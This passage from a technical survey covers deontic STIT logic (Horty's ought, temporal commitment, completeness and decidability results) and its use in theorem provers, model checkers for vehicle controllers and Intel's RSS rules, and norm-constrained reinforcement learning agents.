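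| ⊗ˢiφ→◇Kiφ | i can knowingly do whatever i subjectively ought to do. |
| ⊗ˢiφ→Ki□⊗ˢiφ | i knows that the duty is settled. |

An acknowledged weakness of the completeness proof is that it uses models with two value functions, one for each ought, although nothing in the philosophy requires two. The axioms are also sound for models with a single function, but the proof establishes completeness for those models only if the language omits the objective ought.

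Neither ought takes probabilities into account. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, added a third, under which i ought to bring about whatever results from every action that has the highest expected value given i's beliefs. If x is 5 and i is 90 percent sure of heads, betting on heads has an expected value of 9, and i ought to do it. At even odds all three options are worth 5 and no duty follows. In the paper's example, an anaesthetist relies on a chart that wrongly shows that the patient's stomach is empty. The patient dies, but given her justified belief, the anaesthetist did what she ought to have done. This ought also answers McNamara's complaint that a small chance of a fatal crash cancels the duty to keep an appointment. The paper reports that the resulting logic is complete and decidable.

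### Time and commitment

Horty's models contain a tree of moments, but Murakami's axioms concern only one moment. *Temporal STIT logic and its application to normative reasoning* (Lorini 2013) added the tense operators Gφ ("φ will always be true") and Hφ ("φ has always been true"), and their counterparts Fφ ("φ will be true at some point") and Pφ ("φ was true at some point"). [Ag]φ means that all agents together see to it that φ, and ⟨Ag⟩φ means that their joint choice leaves φ possible.

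Lorini needed [Ag] for the axiom that connects choice with time:

F◇φ→⟨Ag⟩Fφ

If φ will be possible at some later moment, then φ can still come true given what all agents are doing now. Suppose Ann will be at a station tomorrow, where she can take the train or the bus. The train history and the bus history both run through tomorrow's moment at the station, so nothing anyone does today can separate them. Even if Ann will take the bus, today's joint choice still allows the train. This is Horty's condition that no present choice can separate histories that share a later moment. An equivalent form is [Ag]Gφ→G□φ, which means that if everyone's present choice guarantees that φ will always hold, then φ will be settled at every later moment.

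In the relational models, each world is one point on one history, and worlds that are alternatives to each other form a moment. The difficult part of the completeness proof is ensuring that no moment lies in its own future, because no axiom can express this. Lorini instead uses the rule that if (□¬p∧□(Gp∧Hp))→φ is a theorem and p does not occur in φ, then φ is a theorem. The proposition p names the present moment, since it is false throughout that moment and true at all earlier and later points. The proof builds a model from consistent sets of formulas that contain such names. In that model the joint choice may be narrower than the overlap of the individual choices, so a final step copies worlds until the two coincide, without changing the truth of any formula. Van Berkel and Lyon's *Cut-free Calculi and Relational Semantics for Temporal STIT Logics* (2019) gives the same logic a cut-free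 calculus, in which proofs need no auxiliary lemmas.

An *achievement obligation* is a duty to bring something about at some point in the future. Lorini explains it only in words, but gives a formula for *commitment*, which is an achievement obligation owed to a particular person. The atom vij means "i is not fulfilling i's commitment to j". With F\* for "now or later" and G\* for "now and always", i is committed to j to ensure φ when

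Ci:jφ = □(¬F\*[i]φ→G\*vij) ∧ ¬[i]φ

A referee has agreed to review papers for a conference chair but is not yet reviewing them. On every history where the referee never reviews them, the referee wrongs the chair from now on. The commitment has no deadline, so a review that arrives ten years late still fulfils it. Lorini left deadlines to future work.

A commitment persists until the agent carries it out, which Lorini expresses as Ci:jφ→F(¬[i]φ→Ci:jφ). This holds because of the principle about shared later moments. Suppose the referee has done nothing by Friday. By the original commitment, every history through Friday's moment contains either a review at some point or a permanent violation. The review cannot have come before Friday, because until then the referee's choices were the same on each of these histories as on the actual one. The commitment therefore still holds on Friday. Lorini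 concedes that, as a result, the chair cannot release the referee.

Another listed theorem, that commitment to φ∧ψ implies commitment to φ and commitment to ψ, is wrong. Suppose i has promised to lend j a car and a motorbike at the same time, and now lends only the car. The promise still stands, but by the last part of the definition i is not committed to lending the car, because i is already lending it.

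Like Broersen's logic, Lorini's system marks violations with a special atom and does not use values or dominance. It does not contain Horty's ought, but later work on that ought took its treatment of time from Lorini's system.

### Horty's ought in time

In 2019 van Berkel and Lyon combined Murakami's axioms for choice and obligation with Lorini's axioms for tense and joint action. The resulting language can express that i ought to see to it that φ happens later (⊗iFφ), or that i will later have a duty to see to it that φ (F⊗iφ). No axiom contains both ⊗i and a tense operator, so the system does not guarantee that an unfulfilled duty persists.

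They proved the axioms complete both for value-free models and for models with values and dominance. The values belong to worlds, so a history can be worth 5 today and 2 tomorrow, whereas in Horty's models it keeps one value throughout. Horty's models are a special case, so the axioms remain sound for them, but the theorem does not establish completeness for them.

Van Berkel and Lyon chose this arrangement because of what happens when whole histories have fixed values of 0 or 1. Their concern is *contrary-to-duty* obligations, which arise when someone has broken another duty. Suppose that Ann has promised to visit a friend. If she goes, she ought to return a book she borrowed. If she stays at home, she ought to phone and apologise. Four values represent this easily:

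| | Does the later duty | Neglects the later duty |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 3 | 2 |
| Stays at home | 1 | 0 |

If histories can only have the values 0 and 1, visiting cannot strictly dominate staying at home while Ann has a further duty that she could break after either choice. Returning the book must be better than keeping it, and phoning must be better than silence, so the better history in each pair gets 1 and the other gets 0. Visiting and keeping the book (0) is then worse than staying at home and phoning (1), so visiting no longer dominates and the duty to visit disappears.

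The general argument starts from moments where all remaining histories have the same value. Every choice there is optimal, so only what is settled is obligatory, and nobody can break such a duty. As time passes, the set of remaining histories can only shrink or stay the same, so no breakable duty can ever arise again. Now let i and j each have two choices and one breakable duty. With values of 0 and 1, each outcome in one set is at least as good as each outcome in another only if the first set contains only 1s or the second only 0s. Applying this to both agents' choices leaves three patterns:

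| Both comply | Exactly one complies | Neither complies | Breakable duties can arise later only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 1 | all 1 | some 0 | both agents fail |
| some 1 | all 0 | all 0 | both agents comply |
| all 1 | any values | all 0 | exactly one agent fails |

In the middle row, a single failure by either agent permanently ends all breakable duties. Van Berkel and Lyon consider all three patterns unacceptable because people who have broken a duty should still be able to have others.

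The argument also limits Murakami's result that values of 0 and 1 are enough. That result holds for formulas about a single moment. With tense operators, the following formula can be true when histories have many values, as in Ann's case, but never when each has a fixed value of 0 or 1:

⊗i(p∧F(⊗iq∧¬□q)) ∧ ◇(¬p∧F(⊗ir∧¬□r))

Here p stands for "Ann visits", q for "she returns the book" and r for "she phones". Second-best and third-best outcomes therefore matter once duties can follow one another, although they made no difference to Murakami's axioms. Assigning values of 0 and 1 afresh at each moment avoids the problem, but a history's value can then change from moment to moment.

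Van Berkel and Lyon left open whether their logic and Lorini's are decidable, though Lorini expected that his was. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, showed that a closely related logic is complete and decidable. Its axioms for choice and obligation yield the same theorems as Murakami's, but its time proceeds in steps, with operators for "next" and "until" and none for the past, so the result does not settle the two earlier cases. Their decision procedure may need memory that grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, a bound they call very rough. For a similar logic without obligation or the operator for all agents, they cite a proof by Boudou and Lorini that the decision problem is complete for doubly exponential time.

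The "next" operator also lets Rong and Ding describe how people create duties. Nothing an agent does now can change what anyone ought to do now, but accepting an offer for a phone can create duties at the next step for the buyer to pay and the seller to hand it over. Their models stipulate which actions are allowed at each step, and Rong and Ding acknowledge that they do not explain why norms persist or lapse.

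## From logic to software: provers, model checkers and learning agents (2005–2026)

Software can work with Horty's ought in two ways. A *theorem prover* checks whether a duty follows from given assumptions, which requires rules of inference. A *model checker* determines whether a particular system, such as a car's controller, has a given duty, and it needs only Horty's definitions of choice, value and dominance to do so.

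### Two robots in a hospital

In 2005 Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello encoded a proof system for Horty's logic in Athena, an interactive system for writing and checking proofs. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposed that robots should perform only actions they can prove permissible under an ethical code chosen by people. If the prover cannot settle a case, the robot stops and people decide.

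Their example is set in an intensive care unit. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support, and robot R2 looks after a patient who needs an expensive painkiller. R1 could switch off the life support to obtain organs for five other people, and R2 could delay the painkiller to save money. The best outcome is that neither happens. For each of four codes, the prover had to say whether the best outcome follows:

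| Code | R1 ought to | R2 ought to | Does the best outcome follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | switch off life support | (no duty) | No |
| J\* | switch off life support | delay the painkiller | No |
| O | (no duty) | give the painkiller on time | No |
| O\* | keep life support on | give the painkiller on time | Yes |

Code O fails because it leaves R1 free to switch off the life support.

Bringsjord and colleagues get from duties to actions by assuming that a robot does φ whenever it ought to see to it that it ought to see to φ. They regard this nested duty as more demanding than an ordinary one, but under Murakami's axioms the two are equivalent for an agent's own actions. If ⊗iφ is true, its truth is settled, and every agent ought to see to whatever is settled, so ⊗i⊗iφ is true too. The assumption therefore means that the robots do everything they ought to do. This is harmless as a premise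 about how these two robots behave, but as an axiom it would make ⊗iφ imply □φ, so no agent could break a duty.

Bringsjord and colleagues identify their logic as the one Murakami had axiomatized, but they implemented their own proof theory instead of using her axioms. The hospital example hardly tests the logic, because the codes state the duties outright and the program never compares choices. Any logic that assigns duties to agents would give the same four answers. According to Lyon and van Berkel, the Athena encoding lacked a proof search that always stops, automatic construction of explicit proofs, and an explanation when no proof exists.

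### Searching for a proof or a countermodel

Lyon and van Berkel's own procedure, published in 2024, supplies all three. It starts from the formula in question and tries systematically to make it false. At each stage it works on a *labelled sequent*, an expression of the form

R ⇒ Γ

The left side of a sequent lists facts about the structure of a model. R[i]wu means that worlds w and u lie in the same choice of agent i, and I⊗iw means that w is ideal for i. The right side lists formulas, each labelled with the world where it is evaluated, as in w:φ. The sequent is valid if at least one formula on the right is true whenever everything on the left holds. The search looks for a model in which everything on the left holds and every formula on the right is false.

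The rules come from the value-free models, not from Murakami's axioms, although they prove the same theorems. One condition on those models is that every world in the same choice as an ideal world is also ideal. The matching rule lets the search add I⊗iu once it has I⊗iw and R[i]wu. This is how the search proves that ought implies can, ⊗ip→◇[i]p:

1. Suppose the formula is false. Then ⊗ip is true and ◇[i]p is false.
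2. By another rule, some world z is ideal for i.
3. Since ◇[i]p is false, [i]p is false at z, so some world u in the same choice as z makes p false.
4. By the rule just described, u is ideal for i.
5. Since ⊗ip is true, p is true at u, which contradicts step 3.

Every attempt to falsify the formula ends in a contradiction, and the steps in reverse order form a proof.

Without further precautions, the search may never end. Lyon and van Berkel give the example ◇[1]p∨◇[2]q, for two agents with at most two choices each. A single world where p and q are both false falsifies it, but the search keeps adding new worlds. To make [1]p false at one world, it adds a world where p is false. There [2]q must also be false, so it adds a world where q is false. There [1]p must be false in turn, and so on forever. They point out that the same example also prevents an earlier procedure by Negri and Pavlović,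 for stit logic without obligations, from terminating.

The remedy is *loop checking*. The search stops developing a new world if that world has the same formulas as an earlier world on its branch and is ideal for the same agents. Only parts of the original formula can appear, so repetitions are bound to occur. Independence needs a similar restriction. For each combination of choices, the search adds a world they share, but it does not combine these worlds again, because each lies in choices that the search has already combined.

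If the search stops without a contradiction, the last sequent describes a countermodel. The countermodel's worlds are the labels the search did not block, and any link to a blocked label leads instead to the earlier label it repeats.

Lyon and van Berkel apply the procedure to practical questions such as *duty checking*, which means determining whether known duties and facts imply a further duty. In their model of the cyclists Jade and Kai, each ought to keep left, and they collide if exactly one of them does. It does not follow that Jade ought to see to it that there is no collision. The model itself is a countermodel, because if Jade keeps left, as she ought to, and Kai keeps right, they still collide.

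In their worked example of duty checking, Yara has promised to return a hammer before noon. The fact that walking would get her there in time does not imply that she ought to walk, since the search returns a model in which she arrives on time by other means. If she can arrive in time only by walking, the search finds a proof that she ought to walk.

*Compliance checking* tests whether a planned action would break a duty. Suppose Jade is thinking of riding on the right. The procedure checks whether the assumptions imply a duty not to ride on the right. They do, because she has a duty to keep left, and keeping left excludes keeping right. Checking only that riding on the right is consistent with her having that duty would not reveal the violation, because people can and do break their duties. The procedure can still miss a violation if the assumptions leave out a relevant fact. It allows Yara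 to take the car because nothing in the assumptions connects the car with arriving late, and it would give the same answer if the car had a flat tyre that nobody had entered.

The procedure can also detect conflicting promises. If Yara has promised to collect a parcel as well, and doing so would make her late with the hammer, the procedure derives a contradiction. It cannot determine which promise she should keep, because anything follows from a contradiction.

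Lyon and van Berkel prove that the search always stops, although the known complexity of stit logic means it can take a very long time. They leave writing and testing a prover to future work.

### Does this car have this duty?

The model checker that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas built in 2021 uses Horty's semantics and no axioms. The content of an agent's obligation can be any formula of CTL\*, a standard language for verifying programs. CTL\* can express conditions such as "there is never a collision" or "on some path the car reaches the exit".

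The system to be checked is a weighted automaton, which has finitely many nodes connected by arrows, each carrying an action and a numerical weight. One action may lead to several nodes, because the environment is unpredictable. Unrolling the automaton produces a tree of moments and histories like Horty's. A function turns the weights along a history into a single value, which can be their minimum, their long-run average, or a sum that discounts later weights. For example, if the weights are times to collision and the function takes the minimum, the value of a history is the shortest time to collision along it.

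To check whether the agent ought to see to it that φ, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. For each action available now, it builds a version of the automaton that must begin with that action.
2. It computes the highest and lowest value of any history in that version.
3. It discards an action if the lowest value of some other action exceeds its highest value.
4. For each remaining action, it calls an existing model checker to test whether φ holds on every history that begins with it.

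The agent has the duty if all the remaining actions pass. Excluding step 2, the running time grows exponentially with the length of the formula but only moderately with the size of the automaton.

Step 3 departs from Horty's definition because, like the version of dominance in Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, it ignores states. In the first example of dominance, the ranges 3–8 for K1 and 1–6 for K2 overlap, so the algorithm finds no duty to take K1. The difference does not affect the axioms, but a model checker must be right about a particular model. Ties cause a smaller discrepancy. If one action is worth 0 to 5 and another 5 to 9, the algorithm keeps the first, although Horty's definition would discard it.

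Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested a published controller by Alain Girault for joining, following and leaving a highway. If every car uses this controller, no collisions occur. Using a model checker, however, they found that a car with the controller has no duty to avoid collisions, except at the node where it has decided not to enter the highway. Another driver could always crash into the car, so none of its actions guarantees safety, and in this logic ought implies can. Even given that no collision will occur, the car has no duty to ensure that none does, because its best actions do not rule one out.

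They then changed the automaton so that a collision requires a mistake by both cars, and gave the car a choice between yielding and not yielding as it joins the highway. At that point the answers depend on the weights:

| | Original controller | Weights favour yielding | Weights favour not yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car ought to avoid a collision at the next step | No | Yes | No |
| It may refrain from deliberately waiting for the right of way | Yes, trivially | No | Yes |
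| It may deliberately go without the right of way | No | No | Yes |

Engineers can therefore use the checker to find out which duties their weights imply, but not whether those duties are the right ones. For example, with the weights in the last column, the car could cause a crash while doing everything it ought to do.

### A gap in Intel's driving rules

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also used the logic to examine Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from Intel's Mobileye division that is meant to prevent all accidents if every car follows it. They formalized four of the six rules and found the other two too vague.

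Even the short rule "right of way is given, not taken" was difficult to formalize. The first version says that each car ought to see to it that either it does not proceed or all the others have given way. This implies that a car that is skidding and cannot help proceeding ought to make everyone else give way, which is unreasonable. The replacement, a duty not to proceed unless the right of way has been granted, has the same problem. It implies that a skidding car ought to see to it that it is granted the right of way.

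Their main criticism is that RSS makes a car responsible only for accidents between itself and another car. A driver who brakes repeatedly may cause the car behind to brake too, and a third car to hit that car. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas read RSS as allowing a car to "refrain from refraining" from facilitating such an accident. With the deliberative version of [i], refraining from φ means not seeing to φ although one could. An agent who refrains from refraining from φ therefore sees to φ, so on this reading RSS allows cars to facilitate accidents between others.

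The objection is good, but the formal argument captures little of it. The problem is the same as with the gunman and the wind. An agent sees to an accident only if the agent's choice guarantees it, and erratic braking almost never guarantees a crash between two other cars.

### From dominance to expected value

Chance is a problem for any program based on Horty's definition, because the definition uses sure-thing reasoning, which does not apply to chance. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas addressed this in 2022 with *Expected Act Utilitarianism*, which keeps the form of Horty's ought but ranks actions by expected value. Its models are Markov decision processes, which are standard in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by collecting rewards. In each situation the agent chooses an action, which leads to new situations with known probabilities, and receives a reward.

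An action is now optimal if no other has a higher expected value, assuming that the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. The agent ought to see to φ if every optimal action guarantees φ. In the table with values 8, 3, 6 and 1, if a coin toss replaces the other agent, K1 has the higher expected value at any odds, so the agent ought to take it. The belief-based ought of Ramírez Abarca and Broersen also uses expected value, but takes its probabilities from the agent's beliefs. Using expected value brings back a duty that Horty wanted to avoid. Someone who can keep 5 dollars or gamble them for a 60 percent chance of 10 ought to gamble, because the gamble has an expected value of 6 dollars.

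The formula φ can include probabilities. For example, a drone can have a duty to see to it that the probability of its never flying over a playground is at least 75 percent.

A remaining limitation is that the agent's present action must guarantee φ whatever the agent does later. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) therefore added a *strategic* ought, based on an idea of Horty's. The agent ought to see to φ if every optimal strategy guarantees φ, where an optimal strategy is a plan that chooses an optimal action at every moment. Suppose the best plan is to take K1 now and K3 next, which secures φ, but after K1 the agent could also take K4, which does not. The agent then has a strategic duty to secure φ, but no duty to do so by K1 alone.

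This version is also easy to check. The program computes an optimal strategy, deletes all other actions, and uses an existing model checker to test whether φ holds in what is left. If several strategies are optimal, the program picks one, so it can report a duty that would not hold under another. For a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 situations and over three million transitions, the paper's listed times for checking strategic duties ranged from 21 to 25 seconds.

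### Learning to comply

Suppose the check fails because the strategy that earns the most reward breaks the norm. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave the rewards alone and adjust the probabilities with which the agent takes each action. Their main test is a drone that has to carry hazardous material to a hospital in high winds. The fastest route is worth about 142 but is almost certain to cross the playground. They compared three methods of finding a strategy that avoids the playground with a probability of at least 75 percent:

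- Moving in small steps between the safest strategy and the most rewarding one found nothing better than the safest strategy itself.
- Improving reward and safety at the same time made the drone almost certain to avoid the playground, but reduced the expected value to just under 110.
- Improving safety whenever the probability was below 75 percent, and reward whenever it was above, kept the probability near 75 percent and raised the expected value to almost 120.

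The third method scores higher because it takes all the risk the norm permits. A drone that took a route worth 142 on a quarter of its flights and a safe route worth 110 on the rest would average 118. The norm allows this, so whether the behaviour is acceptable depends on whether 75 percent was the right threshold.

In another test, the agent had to discover the rewards in 24 random grid worlds while usually avoiding squares with coins. A "shield" blocked forbidden actions during learning. When the agent pursued only reward, it learned a strategy that would comply less than 20 percent of the time without the shield. With the alternating method, compliance rose during learning but on average levelled off below the required 75 percent.

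Horty defines duty in terms of value, and these experiments loosen that connection. The drone's best strategy crosses the playground, so its own rewards give it no duty to stay away, and the adjusted strategy is not optimal by those rewards. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, address this by distinguishing two reward functions. The explicit one describes the agent's task, and the norm follows from the implicit one as duties follow from value in Horty's logic. For instance, a home-care robot may earn reward for finishing its tasks quickly, while the norms require breakfast to come after the shower on most days and allow the person to linger over coffee.

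Their algorithm modifies policy improvement, a standard method that repeatedly replaces a strategy with a better one, to take the norm into account at every step. They prove that it converges to a local maximum, a strategy that satisfies the norm and that the algorithm cannot improve further, although a quite different strategy might yield more reward. They also ran it on small sample problems. Unlike the drone's strategies, theirs involve no random choices, so they cannot mix a risky route with a safe one to meet a threshold exactly. The algorithm uses none of Murakami's axioms, and the convergence proof needs no stit logic. They use Horty's semantics, with expected value in place of dominance, only to explain why the constraint counts as an obligation.
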